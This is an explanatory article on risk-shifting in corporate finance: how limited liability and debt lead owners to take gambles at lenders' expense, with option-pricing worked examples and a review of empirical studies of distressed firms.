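# Risk-Shifting: How Capped Losses and Uncapped Gains Reward Risk

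## Limited liability, debt and who bears a firm's losses

Risk-shifting occurs when owners choose a riskier asset or project, knowing they will keep the gains if it succeeds and leave part of the loss to others if it fails. Economists also call it asset substitution because, in the standard case, a company's owners swap a safe asset for a risky one after the company has borrowed money. The owners can profit from the swap even when it lowers the combined wealth of everyone with a stake in the outcome. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compared the owner's position to playing poker on money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with the player's own liability limited to a very small stake. Such a player has reason to bet on hands he would fold if all the money were his.

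### What a company owes its owners and its lenders

A company raises money mainly by borrowing, through bank loans or bonds, or by selling shares. It owes its lenders a fixed sum on a fixed date but promises its shareholders nothing definite. The shareholders own the equity, which is whatever remains after the firm has paid its debts. The SEC, the American securities regulator, warns in its *Investor Bulletin* on bankruptcy that bondholders, suppliers and employees are all paid before holders of common stock, whose shares are usually worthless afterwards even if the company survives.

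Two short formulas capture the division. Let V be the value of everything the firm has on the day its debt falls due, and D the amount it owes. The lenders receive V or D, whichever is smaller. The owners receive V − D, or zero if that figure is negative. The lenders' claim therefore has a ceiling and the owners' claim has a floor. (The owners' formula is also that of a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, and financial economists value equity by the same methods.)

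Leverage is the use of borrowing to hold more assets than the owners could buy with their own money. A firm with assets of 110 and debts of 100 has equity of 10, so its assets are eleven times its equity. If the assets gain 5 per cent, the equity rises 55 per cent to 15.5, and if they lose 5 per cent, it falls to 4.5. A loss of a little over 9 per cent leaves the owners with nothing, and the lenders bear any further losses.

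A firm in that last position is insolvent. American law has two tests, and the section *Insolvency* of the Hawaii Revised Statutes gives both: a debtor is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets at a fair valuation, and the law presumes insolvency if the debtor generally does not pay its debts as they come due. The tests can give different results, because a firm whose assets have lost most of their value may keep paying its bills for years with new borrowing. Meanwhile, the owners still control a business in which they have nothing left to lose.

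### Limited liability and the case for it

Limited liability is the legal rule that caps owners' losses at what they invested in a company, so they need not pay its remaining debts. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, give the example of someone who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. They add that someone who buys a $100 bond, or sells the firm $100 of goods on credit, also risks only that amount. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, shareholders do not owe the corporation's debts unless its charter says so or they are liable for their own conduct.

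As Jensen and Meckling observed, limited liability moves losses from shareholders to creditors rather than eliminating them, and creditors who anticipate this will charge for it. Anyone defending limited liability therefore has to explain why the parties are better off when creditors bear those losses.

Limited liability is usually explained by the need to raise capital from many people who will not run the business. Without it, shareholders would risk their houses and savings, and a wealthy person would hesitate to buy even one share. Spreading money over many companies, which ordinarily reduces risk, would increase it, because the failure of any one of them could ruin the investor. Shares would also be hard to trade. If creditors could pursue shareholders for the whole of a debt, they would go after the rich ones, so the same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one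 and could have no single market price. Each shareholder would have to monitor the others' wealth, in case they sold their shares to someone who could not pay. Jensen and Meckling used General Motors as an example and thought it easily conceivable that this monitoring would cost more than the higher interest that creditors demand for accepting limited liability.

Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that limited liability makes it easier for firms to take worthwhile risks. Investors whose whole fortunes were exposed would want managers to turn down some ventures, such as new products, that are worth more than they cost but might fail badly. Some of the extra risk that limited liability encourages is therefore worth taking, and the objection to risk-shifting applies only to gambles that reduce total value.

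Limited liability seems very useful to large companies, but perhaps not essential to their existence. Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, notes that active stock markets developed only with the rise of limited liability in the nineteenth century. But American Express had unlimited liability until 1965, and appears to have been the last publicly traded company in the United States to have it, according to Weinstein (2008), in *Don't Buy Shares without It*. In *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, Bogle, Campbell and colleagues found that British insurance companies used some form of shareholder liability from 1830, and that the last of it disappeared only by 1975. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they report that insurers became more likely to cut shareholder liability as they grew, and that their size and stability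 reassured customers instead. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves doubted that the legal rule matters much between a firm and its lenders, since the two could write the same limit into their contracts.

### A worse project that pays the owners more

The incentive to shift risk depends on the distinction between a project's average outcome and the spread of its outcomes. The average, or expected value, is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Variance measures the spread as the average squared distance between the possible outcomes and the expected value. A project that yields 100 for certain has an expected value of 100 and a variance of zero. A coin toss between 150 and 50 has the same expected value but a variance of 2,500. A coin toss between 200 and 0 also has an expected value of 100, but its variance is 10,000.

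Suppose the firm choosing among these projects owes 100. With the certain project, the lenders receive 100 and the owners nothing. With the toss between 150 and 50, the owners get 50 half the time, or 25 on average, and the lenders' average falls to 75. With the widest toss, each side averages 50. The firm as a whole is worth 100 in every case, so the greater spread only moves value from lenders to owners.

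Jensen and Meckling compare two investments with the same cost and expected payoff but different variance. They found that an owner who commits to one before selling claims on it is indifferent between them, because buyers know which project they are funding and price the claims accordingly. But an owner who borrows before choosing prefers the investment with higher variance.

The same incentives can lead a firm to take a gamble that destroys value. Suppose the firm owes 100 and can choose between a safe project that yields 110 for certain and a risky one that yields 200 or 0 with equal chance.

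| | Firm's total | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Risky project, success | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky project, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky project, on average | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The risky project is worth 10 less than the safe one, but the owners gain 40 by choosing it. In Jensen and Meckling's accounting, the owners' gain equals the amount taken from the lenders (50) minus the fall in the value of the whole firm (10). The owners therefore benefit from choosing the worse project whenever the amount taken from the lenders exceeds the fall in the firm's value.

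The gamble could be far worse and still attract the owners. If its chance of success fell from 50 per cent to 11 per cent, the risky project would be worth 22 on average, against 110 for the safe one. The owners' share would still average 11, more than the 10 they would get from the safe project.

This result requires both debt and limited liability. If the owners had to cover any shortfall, failure would cost them 100, the gamble would be worth zero to them on average, and they would take the safe 10. If the firm owed nothing, they would compare 110 with 100 and choose the safe 110. In this example, the owners begin to prefer the gamble once the debt passes 20. Below that level, they have enough of their own money in the firm that losing the safe return outweighs the chance of a large gain.

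These calculations assume that owners care only about averages. A founder with all her savings in the firm might well prefer a guaranteed 10 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. But limited liability also makes it safe to hold small stakes in many companies. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, argues that shareholders who do so behave almost as if indifferent to risk, because unrelated gains and losses tend to even out across the portfolio. Managers cannot spread their risk across many jobs, so they may be more cautious than shareholders would like, unless their pay gives them a reason to take risks.

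### Lenders, guarantors and strangers

Limited liability is one source of a wider problem that economists call moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Easterbrook and Fischel point out that abolishing limited liability would not end moral hazard, since any person or firm with too few assets to cover the harm it may do has the same incentive. How serious the problem becomes depends a good deal on whether the loss falls on lenders who agreed to terms, a public guarantor, or strangers who never agreed to take the risk.

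Lenders can protect themselves by paying less for a firm's debt when they expect it to gamble. Leaving interest aside, a lender who expects the safe project will pay 100 today for the firm's promise to repay 100. If she expects the gamble, she will pay only 50 for the same promise. The owners then have 50 in cash and equity worth 50, for a total of 100. A believable commitment to the safe project would have given them 100 in cash and equity worth 10, so they lose 10. Jensen and Meckling concluded that owners who face alert lenders bear the whole cost of their own incentive to gamble, and so have good reason to restrict their own choices. They can do this with covenants, which are clauses in the loan contract that restrict such things as dividends and further borrowing. In the extreme case, no one will lend at all, as in their illustration of a firm that seeks to borrow $100,000,000 when the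 entrepreneur has put in $10,000.

Covenants and interest rates protect lenders only partly. A covenant that ruled out every risky choice would have to cover most of the firm's operations, and lenders would almost have to run the business themselves to enforce it. Interest rates protect lenders only if they foresee the danger when they sign. Once a loan is in place at a fixed rate, an unexpected opportunity or run of losses can again tempt the firm to take risks at the lenders' expense. Small creditors may not check for danger at all. Easterbrook and Fischel give the example of someone who sells a chair on thirty days' credit and won't investigate the buyer's finances.

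If a government promises to repay the lenders, they receive 100 whichever project the firm chooses. If the firm chooses the gamble, the guarantor pays out 100 half the time, and the owners still receive 50 on average. The lenders therefore have no reason to raise the interest rate or insist on covenants. Easterbrook and Fischel predicted that both shareholders and lenders would likewise stop monitoring the managers if a private insurance policy covered all the losses from a bankruptcy. A guarantor can charge riskier firms more or forbid the gamble, as a careful lender would, but if it charges every firm the same, the owners keep the gain from added risk.

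Strangers whom a company may injure or poison have never done business with it, so they cannot demand a higher rate in advance. The incentive to take risks at their expense can arise even if the firm has no debt. Simkovic gives an example with no lender. An investor with $900 million can enter a venture that has a 90 per cent chance of earning $500 million and a 10 per cent chance of doing $4.5 billion of damage. The venture's expected value is zero when everyone's gains and losses are counted. But the investor can lose no more than his $900 million, so he expects to make $360 million. If he puts the venture into a company that needs only $100 million of capital, limited liability protects the rest of his fortune and his expected profit rises to $440 million. The additional $80 million comes entirely from the people who would suffer the damage.

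The argument that firms and creditors could have agreed on limited liability anyway does not apply to accident victims, who never had a chance to bargain. Some legal scholars, including Henry Hansmann, whose argument Simkovic reports, therefore accept limited liability for loans but reject it for accidents. Easterbrook and Fischel thought the problem was smaller than critics claimed. They argued that many firms insure themselves for more than their capital, partly because managers fear for their jobs, and that insurers, unlike victims, can charge for risk. But they conceded that insurance policies exclude very large losses.

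## Equity as an option: why risk can raise its value

A firm's assets can end the year at almost any value, so valuing the owners' claim takes more than averaging two outcomes, as with a coin toss. If V is again the value of the assets when the debt D falls due, the owners receive max(V − D, 0), the larger of V − D and zero, and the lenders receive min(V, D), the smaller of V and D. These payoffs always add up to V, so anything that raises the value of the owners' claim without raising the value of the firm must lower the value of the lenders' claim.

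### The owners' right to buy back the firm

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, and its holder uses it only if the asset is worth more than that price. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, pointed out that the shareholders of an indebted company hold such a right over the company's assets. They imagined a company that owns nothing but shares in another firm and has issued bonds that pay a single fixed sum after ten years. The company then sells those shares, repays the bondholders if it can, and gives anything left to its own shareholders. In effect, the bondholders own the assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back by repaying the debt. If the assets are worth less than the debt, the shareholders let the option lapse and lose nothing more.

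Earlier formulas for option prices contained quantities that nobody could measure, such as the return investors would demand for holding an option. Black and Scholes avoided this problem by combining the option with the underlying asset. Suppose an option's price moves half as far as the share's. An investor who buys one share and sells two options gains on one side roughly what he loses on the other when the share price moves slightly. If he keeps adjusting the proportions as prices change, he bears no risk, so his position must earn the riskless rate of interest, and only one option price gives that return.

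Applied to a company's equity, their formula is:

E = V₀ × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V₀/D) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The symbols mean the following:

- E is the value of the equity today, and V₀ is the value of the firm's assets today.
- D is the debt, due in a single payment T years from now.
- r is the riskless rate of interest, and multiplying by e^(−rT) converts a payment due in T years into its value today.
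- σ is the volatility of the assets, which is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of their yearly return.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and N(d) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below d.

N(d₂) is the chance that the firm repays its debt, calculated as if its assets grew on average at the riskless rate. The second term is today's value of the repayment, multiplied by that chance. The first term is today's value of the assets the owners keep in the outcomes where they repay. The assets' expected growth is not in the formula because today's price V₀ already reflects it.

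The lenders' claim is worth the rest, V₀ − E. Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, built a model of bond prices on this basis. Carr, in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*, a 2006 profile of Merton, explains it with a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. A risky bond is worth as much as a riskless promise of the same sum, minus the value of a put on the firm's assets. The owners hold that put, since they can hand the assets to the lenders and be rid of the debt, however little the assets are worth. (A government that insures a bank's deposits takes the lenders' place on the losing side of it.)

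The formula assumes that volatility and the interest rate stay constant, asset values move without jumps, trading costs nothing, and the firm pays no dividends and has only one debt. Black and Scholes noted that if the debt carries regular interest, the shares become an option on an option, because each interest payment buys the right to continue to the next, and the formula no longer applies. Carr reports that Merton's model overvalued short-term corporate debt in a 1984 test, and that later versions did better by allowing for jumps. Analysts also have to infer the value and volatility of the assets from the price and volatility of the shares. Even so, the link between shares and debt has been useful in practice. Xerox's share price fell from $29.75 in March 2000 to $4.63 at the end of the year, and according to Merton, his model signalled trouble for the company's debt before Moody's cut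 it to junk status that December.

Showing that risk can raise the value of equity takes far fewer assumptions than the formula does. The owners' payoff is flat when V is below D and rises one for one with V above it. Spreading the possible values of V more widely around the same average adds to the owners' gains above D, but they don't bear the added losses below it.

### How much a rise in volatility is worth

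A firm has assets of 100 and a debt of 90 due in one year, and the interest rate is zero. If volatility is 10 per cent, d₁ is 1.104 and d₂ is 1.004, so N(d₁) is 0.865 and N(d₂) is 0.842. The equity is worth 86.5 − 75.8, or 10.7, and the debt is worth the remaining 89.3.

If the owners replace the assets with others that are also worth 100 but have a volatility of 40 per cent, the equity rises to 20.6 and the debt falls to 79.4. The owners gain 9.9 at the lenders' expense, although the firm is still worth 100. The chance that it repays its debt in full drops from 84 per cent to 53 per cent.

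The ranges of likely outcomes show where the gain comes from. At 10 per cent volatility, the assets end the year between about 90 and 110 roughly two-thirds of the time. At 40 per cent, the range is about 62 to 138. If the assets reach 138, the owners keep 48, compared with 20 at 110. If the assets fall to 62, the owners get nothing, as they would at 90.

The size of the gain depends on how close the firm is to insolvency. Here the assets are worth 100 throughout and only the debt changes:

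| Debt due in one year | Equity at 10% volatility | Equity at 40% volatility | Gain to owners, loss to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.00 | 50.47 | 0.47 |
| 70 | 30.00 | 33.37 | 3.37 |
| 90 | 10.71 | 20.57 | 9.86 |
| 100 | 3.99 | 15.85 | 11.86 |
| 120 | 0.15 | 9.19 | 9.04 |

The owners of the firm that owes 50 have almost no reason to want more risk. Even at 40 per cent volatility, the assets seldom lose half their value in a year, so the owners would bear nearly all the likely losses themselves. Higher volatility adds the most money to the value of the shares when the debt is about equal to the assets. As a proportion of the shares' existing value, the gain keeps growing as the debt rises further. The firm that owes 120 is insolvent and its shares are worth next to nothing, yet the rise in volatility alone multiplies their value about sixty times.

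### The owners' temptation and the lenders' foresight

Jensen and Meckling used this property of options to explain why the owner in their model, once he has borrowed, prefers the riskier of two equally valuable investments. He promises to make the safer investment, sells bonds at a price based on that promise, and then makes the riskier one. In the example above, the lenders pay 89.3 for a claim that is worth 79.4 after the switch.

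The owner gains at the lenders' expense only if they don't anticipate the switch. Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, likewise studied how unanticipated changes in a firm's assets and financing can affect its debt and its equity differently. If lenders know that the owner is free to switch, they will assume that he will, and in the example they will pay only 79.4 for the promise of 90. The interest rate on the loan is then 13.3 per cent, instead of the 0.8 per cent they would charge if they trusted him not to switch. The owner's 79.4 in cash and 20.6 in equity add up to 100, so no value has moved from the lenders to him.

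A higher interest rate compensates the lenders for the risk but does not remove the owner's reason to take it. Once he has borrowed at 13.3 per cent, a rate that already charges him for the risk, choosing the safe assets would cut his equity from 20.6 to 10.7 and transfer the difference to the lenders.

This is harmless as long as the risky assets are worth as much as the safe ones. Suppose they are worth only 90, again with a volatility of 40 per cent. The equity is then worth 14.3, still 3.6 more than under the safe choice, while the debt is worth 75.7, which is 13.6 less. An owner who has already borrowed will therefore choose assets that reduce the firm's value by 10. But lenders who expect this will pay only 75.7 for the promise of 90, an interest rate of 18.8 per cent. The owner ends up with 90 in cash and equity combined, but would have had 100 if the lenders could have trusted him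 to choose the safe assets.

That missing 10 is what Jensen and Meckling called the residual loss. They defined agency costs as the residual loss plus whatever the parties spend to reduce it, including the lenders' spending on monitoring and the owner's spending on guarantees of his own conduct. An owner facing a residual loss of 10 would gladly pay 4 for a guarantee that he will choose the safe assets, since that leaves him with 96. If the lenders could make sure of it for 2, he would do better to let them, even though they would take the 2 off the price they pay for his bonds. He bears the cost either way, so he has reason to find the cheapest method. (Covenants are the usual one.)

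Who loses therefore depends mainly on whether lenders expected the gamble when they set their terms. They lose if it surprises them, but if they expected it, they receive a fair return on average, even though some of their loans go bad. Researchers disagree about whether the owners then bear the whole cost. *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt* traces the dispute to Barnea, Haugen and Senbet, who argued in 1981 that the cost falls on bondholders because it affects the supply of debt. In 1984, Roberts and Viscione added the costs of avoiding taxes and concluded that owners and bondholders share it.

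### Debt overhang, ordinary risk-taking and fraud

Debt can also lead owners to refuse good projects. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, studied a firm whose value lies in a future investment that its owners can choose not to make. Suppose the firm has no other assets and owes 40, due after the project pays off. The project costs 50 and will certainly return 80, a gain of 30. But the owners would have to put up the 50, and after paying the lenders they would get back only 40. Since they would lose 10 by investing, they refuse, and the lenders get nothing. Economists call this debt overhang. In general, the owners will invest only if the project returns more than its cost and the outstanding debt combined.

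Risk-shifting and debt overhang both arise because owners ignore what happens to the lenders. In risk-shifting, the owners take a bad gamble because the lenders bear much of the loss, while in debt overhang they turn down a good investment because the lenders would receive much of the gain. Overhang arises when the owners would have to put in new money, or give up money they could otherwise have taken out, whereas they can shift risk with assets the firm already holds. The same firm might well do both, betting its remaining cash on a long shot while its shareholders decline to pay for a sound new factory.

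Overhang depends very much on when the debt falls due. If the 40 had come due before the investment decision, the owners would have defaulted, and the lenders would have taken over the firm and made the investment themselves. Myers doubted that a contract could solve the problem when the debt falls due later. Limited liability protects shareholders from having to invest more, and outsiders can rarely prove that a project was worth taking because they depend on the managers' estimates of its value. He found that overhang can also limit how much a firm can borrow. A larger promised repayment makes the owners abandon more projects, so beyond some point, promising lenders more reduces the amount they will lend.

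In ordinary risk-taking, unlike risk-shifting, the owners would choose the same project if they owed nothing. Suppose a drug company gives up a guaranteed 110 for an even chance of 300 or nothing. Its average outcome rises to 150, so owners who care about averages would make the same choice without debt. Lenders owed 100 are still worse off, because half the time they now receive nothing, but the debt did not cause the decision. Risk-shifting also doesn't require owners to enjoy risk, since the owners in the examples so far care only about averages.

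Risk-shifting differs from fraud because it does not require deception. An owner who promises lenders a safe project while planning a risky one may be committing fraud, but he can also openly switch the firm to riskier assets if the loan contract does not forbid it. Owners can also take value from lenders without gambling. In an extreme case that Black and Scholes described, a company sells all its assets and pays the proceeds to shareholders as a dividend, which leaves its bonds worthless.

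### When the incentive weakens

A firm's debt largely determines how bad a gamble its owners will accept. *Agency Models of Capital Structure*, a set of lecture notes, works through a choice between a project with a certain return and a risky one that is equally likely to return anything from 0 to 100. The risky project returns 50 on average, so a firm with no debt takes the safe one whenever it returns more than 50. With a debt of D, the safe project has to return more than 50 + D²/200 before the owners prefer it. The cut-off is 52 for a firm that owes 20, 62.5 for one that owes 50 and 82 for one that owes 80. The distortion is small when a firm borrows modestly, but it grows with the square of the debt.

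Extra risk also stops benefiting owners when it lowers the firm's average value too far. In the earlier example of a firm with assets of 100 and a debt of 90, raising volatility from 10 to 40 per cent benefits the owners unless it cuts the firm's value by more than about a sixth, to below about 83.5. With a debt of only 50, they would reject the same change if it reduced the firm's value by even half a point. Many reckless projects lower a firm's value enough that owners with a reasonable stake of their own would reject them.

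Lenders who can step in early may remove the incentive. In Merton's model, they can take over only on the day the debt falls due. Carr describes a later version, by the company KMV, in which the firm defaults as soon as its value falls below a set threshold. If lenders could seize the firm in the example the moment its assets fell to 90, they would always get their 90 back. The equity would be worth 10 at any volatility, because the owners would bear every loss as well as receive every gain. This works only if lenders can see what the assets are worth and the value falls gradually. A sudden drop from 95 to 60 would cause them a loss before they could act.

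A firm that expects to borrow repeatedly also has a reason not to take such gambles. Jensen and Meckling's owner makes one decision, but most companies return to lenders who remember their past conduct. Choosing the assets worth 90 with a volatility of 40 per cent gains the owners 3.6 if the lenders do not expect it, and gives the firm about a 42 per cent chance of repaying its debt. If the firm repays and has to borrow on the same scale the following year, suspicious lenders will charge for the gamble in advance, leaving the owners 10 worse off than if they had kept the lenders' trust. On average that costs the owners 4.2, already more than the 3.6 they gained. Reputation is a much weaker restraint on a firm that is likely to fail anyway or has no plans to borrow again.

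### How large the loss might be

Economists have disagreed from the beginning about how much this conflict between shareholders and bondholders matters in practice. Fama and Miller, who published a numerical example of it in 1972, thought it was probably unimportant, because investments that raise a firm's value generally benefit both groups. Jensen and Meckling replied that the size of the problem was an empirical question. They needed it to be fairly large, since they were trying to explain why companies do not borrow far more than they do. The obvious alternative explanation was the cost of bankruptcy, but that looked too small. They cited a study by Warner of eleven railroad bankruptcies, in which the cost averaged 2.5 per cent of the firm's value three years before bankruptcy.

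In *Agency Costs, Risk Management, and Capital Structure*, Leland (1998) estimated the loss from risk-shifting with a model calibrated to realistic taxes, default costs and volatility. The firm in the model can switch between low and high risk. Leland compared its value when the owners commit to a risk policy before borrowing with its value when they choose whichever policy suits them after borrowing. The difference in his main case was between 1 and 2 per cent of the firm's value. A firm that could not commit borrowed less, for shorter periods and at higher interest rates, but Leland judged the agency costs to be small across the cases he considered.

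His estimate depends on the gambles available to the firm, and in his model the owners can choose between only two fixed levels of volatility. The estimate also measures the value lost by the firm as a whole, which can be much smaller than the amount that moves from lenders to owners. When volatility rose from 10 to 40 per cent in the example with assets of 100 and a debt of 90, the firm as a whole lost nothing, but lenders who had not expected the change lost 11 per cent of the value of their claim.

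## Do ordinary companies shift risk onto their lenders?

Early tests on ordinary companies found little sign of risk-shifting. Gilje (2015) recounts several in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*. In 1998 Andrade and Kaplan studied 31 financially distressed firms and found no unusually large or risky investments or acquisitions. Rauh found in 2009 that companies' pension funds took less risk as the companies' finances worsened. When Graham and Harvey surveyed chief financial officers in 2001, concern about risk-shifting came last among the reasons for choosing how long to borrow.

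Later tests have produced conflicting results. *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) surveys the research on non-financial firms. About a third of the papers link heavier debt to more risk-taking, a third link it to less, and a third report a U-shape, in which firms with moderate debt take the least risk.

Researchers disagree partly because risk-shifting is hard to test for. A firm's profits or share price can become more volatile because of events its managers did not choose. Firms also do not fall into distress or take on debt at random. One may be in trouble because it has already gambled, while another may borrow heavily because it plans only safe investments. Even a clear rise in risk does not prove risk-shifting unless it leaves lenders worse off.

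### Investing when the future is most uncertain

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, studied when firms invest. A healthy firm has good reason to postpone a large investment when the economy is unusually uncertain, since it can wait to learn whether the investment is worth making. The owners of a distressed firm may prefer to go ahead, because a wide spread of outcomes moves value from the lenders to them. Using forty years of American data, Eisdorfer found that distressed firms invested more when expected volatility was high. Their investments also created less value in uncertain times, as one would expect if the owners were gambling at the lenders' expense.

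This evidence is indirect because the test does not identify individual risky projects. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2013), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, repeated the test with different samples, measures and statistical methods, and found Eisdorfer's full pattern in only a minority of versions. They suspected that the results depended on whether lenders could tell that a firm was in trouble.

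To check, they took 1,610 public American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1983 and 2009 and treated each as truly distressed in the ten years before it filed. They measured how healthy a firm looked to lenders at the time with Altman's Z-score, a common predictor of bankruptcy that combines five financial ratios. Even a year before filing, 38 per cent of the future bankrupts had scores that did not signal distress. In every version of the test, these failing but healthy-looking firms invested more when volatility was high, while in none did failing firms that also looked distressed. The researchers found the same contrast in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

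The weakness here is that the sample was chosen in hindsight. A failed gamble can cause a bankruptcy, so a sample of firms that later went bankrupt probably contains too many that gambled and lost. But this bias would not easily explain why the visibly distressed firms showed no sign of gambling.

### Oil companies that chose safer wells

Gilje used the oil and gas industry to measure directly how risky firms' investments are. An exploratory well searches for a new field or reservoir, while a development well taps one already known to be productive. American companies report their spending on each separately. Gilje collected these figures for 184 firms from 1997 to 2010. Over that period, 26.4 per cent of the firms' exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3 per cent of their development wells.

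Exploration looks like an ideal gamble for a desperate owner. In 27 per cent of the yearly results, firms found reserves worth less than they had spent on exploration, but in 13 per cent they found reserves worth ten times what they had spent. A well also takes only one to a few months to drill, so a big discovery could arrive in time to save the company.

The firms did the opposite of what the theory predicts. On average, they put 32 per cent of their capital spending into exploration and the land for it. A one-standard-deviation rise in leverage lowered that share by 8.5 per cent of its average, to about 29 per cent. Firms also reduced exploration in the years before they went bankrupt.

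Since companies that plan safe investments may borrow more, Gilje also studied the energy price collapses of 1998 and 2008. He compared firms that had similar debts beforehand but owned different mixes of oil and gas, so that falling prices hurt some much more than others. The average chance of default, according to Merton's model, rose from 3 to 44 per cent among the hardest-hit firms and from 4 to 18 per cent in the comparison group. The hardest-hit firms then moved away from exploration relative to the others.

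This is strong evidence of what distressed oil companies did with their drilling budgets. It is weaker evidence of what their owners wanted, because lenders may have kept them from taking more risk. The firms that cut risk most had bank loans, debts that fell due soon, and more and stricter financial covenants. None of the loan contracts restricted exploration itself.

### Changes in the law

A court can change the incentive by deciding whose interests a company's directors must serve. In 1991 William Allen, a Delaware judge, ruled on a fight for control of the film company MGM, which had gone bankrupt within months of a debt-financed buyout. The controlling shareholder complained that a chief executive installed by the bank Credit Lyonnais had favoured creditors. Allen held that directors of a company close to insolvency owe their duty to the whole enterprise and are not merely the shareholders'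 agents.

In a footnote, he imagined a company that owes its bondholders $12 million and whose only asset is a court judgment for $51 million, which is under appeal. The company has a 25 per cent chance of collecting the full sum, a 70 per cent chance of collecting $4 million and a 5 per cent chance of collecting nothing. On average, its claim is worth $15.55 million, so an offer to settle for $17.5 million is a good one for the company. But the shareholders would rather continue the appeal, because after the bondholders are paid, a settlement would leave them $5.5 million, while the appeal gives them a 25 per cent chance of $39 million, or $9.75 million on average.

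Becker and Strömberg (2011), in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts*, treated the ruling as an experiment, because it bound only companies with Delaware charters, about 44 per cent of the 6,608 in their data. They compared how those companies and the others changed from the three years before the ruling to the three years after. Among firms relatively close to default, the volatility of returns on assets fell by 0.76 percentage points more in Delaware than elsewhere, a difference of about a ninth of average volatility. These Delaware firms also invested more and issued more shares, which suggests that the ruling reduced debt overhang as well.

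Share prices give some idea of whether the ruling raised the value of companies or merely moved value to lenders. On the day of the announcement, shares in Delaware companies rose 0.61 per cent relative to others. Lenders seem to have felt safer, since new bonds from Delaware companies became about 11 percentage points less likely to contain any covenants.

Becker and Strömberg say they cannot tell which decisions made the firms less risky. They also have no good explanation for why profits became more volatile at Delaware firms further from default. Rulings in 2004 and 2007 took away creditors' right to sue directors for breaching this duty, but directors can still use the 1991 ruling to defend themselves against shareholders who wanted them to take extreme risks.

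Bankruptcy law also affects the incentive, because it determines what owners keep after a default. Owners who can negotiate for a share of what remains still have something to protect, unlike owners whose lenders can seize everything. Favara, Morellec and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Debt Enforcement, Investment, and Risk Taking Across Countries*, using 18,602 firms in 41 countries. Distressed firms in the countries that enforced debts most strictly had share prices about 37 per cent more volatile than those of similar firms in the most lenient countries.

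Countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also examined reforms that made debts easier to renegotiate, in the United States in 1978 and in France, Italy and Brazil in 2005. After the reforms, firms with a high chance of default took less risk relative to safer firms. Share prices are an imperfect measure of risk-taking, though, because debt makes them more volatile even when a firm's assets stay the same.

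Giving lenders more protection seems to have reduced risk in Delaware but increased it across countries. These findings are compatible because the Delaware ruling affected how directors behaved while the firm was still running, whereas strict enforcement reduces what owners can hope to recover after a default. Lenders may therefore benefit more from having influence before a default than from harsher remedies after it.

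### Firms in the path of a hurricane

Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018), in *In the Path of the Storm*, point out that neither of these legal studies did much to establish whether the extra risk destroyed value. Their own test used hurricanes, which arrive without warning and push some firms closer to failure. (Only about half of the firms with significant exposure to hurricanes insure against them.)

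The researchers treated each company as a portfolio of business segments. They estimated a segment's risk from the share returns of companies that operated only in that industry, and they held these estimates constant over time. A company's measured risk could therefore change only when its managers expanded, shrank or closed a segment. The researchers then compared companies hit by hurricanes with companies that were not, and healthy companies with distressed ones. The second comparison matters because a storm can change a company's prospects in ways unrelated to its debts.

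Moderately distressed firms became riskier after a hurricane. The volatility of their portfolios rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for healthy firms that no hurricane had struck. The 1.2-point rise was larger than at least 90 per cent of the changes in the whole sample. The firms added risk mostly by closing safer segments rather than by buying risky businesses. The most distressed firms reduced their risk slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

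The riskier firms also appear to have made poor choices. They moved new investment towards industries where companies had low market values relative to their assets, a sign of weak growth prospects. Over the next ten years, they were six percentage points more likely to fail than firms that were in worse condition when the hurricane struck. Without a hurricane, moderately distressed firms were ten points less likely to fail than highly distressed ones.

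This is the best evidence among these tests that industrial firms sometimes gamble in ways that harm their lenders. It still depends on industry averages, which may not fit a particular factory or division. A storm could also have destroyed the segment that a firm later closed. The comparison with healthy firms corrects for this only if the damage affected both groups similarly.

### What lenders can see and what they can stop

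The hurricane study also suggests that financial covenants explain why the most distressed firms behaved more cautiously. Many loans contain these covenants, which may cap a firm's debt relative to its earnings or set a minimum for its net worth. A firm that breaches one has technically defaulted, even if it has made every payment. The lender can then demand its money back, or agree to wait in return for more control over what the firm does.

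Highly distressed firms had breached covenants far more often than moderately distressed ones. Aretz and colleagues then split the moderately distressed firms by whether they had breached a covenant. After a hurricane, the firms in compliance took more risk, while those in breach took less. Lenders evidently wanted less risk and got it when a breach gave them the power to insist.

This explains much of the disagreement between the tests. A healthy firm has little to gain from shifting risk, and a firm that has broken its covenants may no longer be free to do it. The danger is greatest in between, when the owners have a reason to gamble and the lenders have not yet stepped in. That period lasts longer if the firm can hide its condition, as the failing firms with healthy Z-scores did. Banks were monitoring the oil companies in Gilje's study, and the companies with the strictest covenants cut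 their risk the most.

If a debt falls due soon, lenders can discourage risk-shifting without a covenant by threatening not to renew the debt. The threat matters because, as Pryshchepa and colleagues found, distressed firms raise far more outside capital than healthy ones. A firm that will not need to borrow again has less reason to fear it. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* compares non-financial firms before and after they issued debt. Their operating risk rose significantly afterwards, and rose more at firms that did not issue debt again and at those with lower credit ratings.

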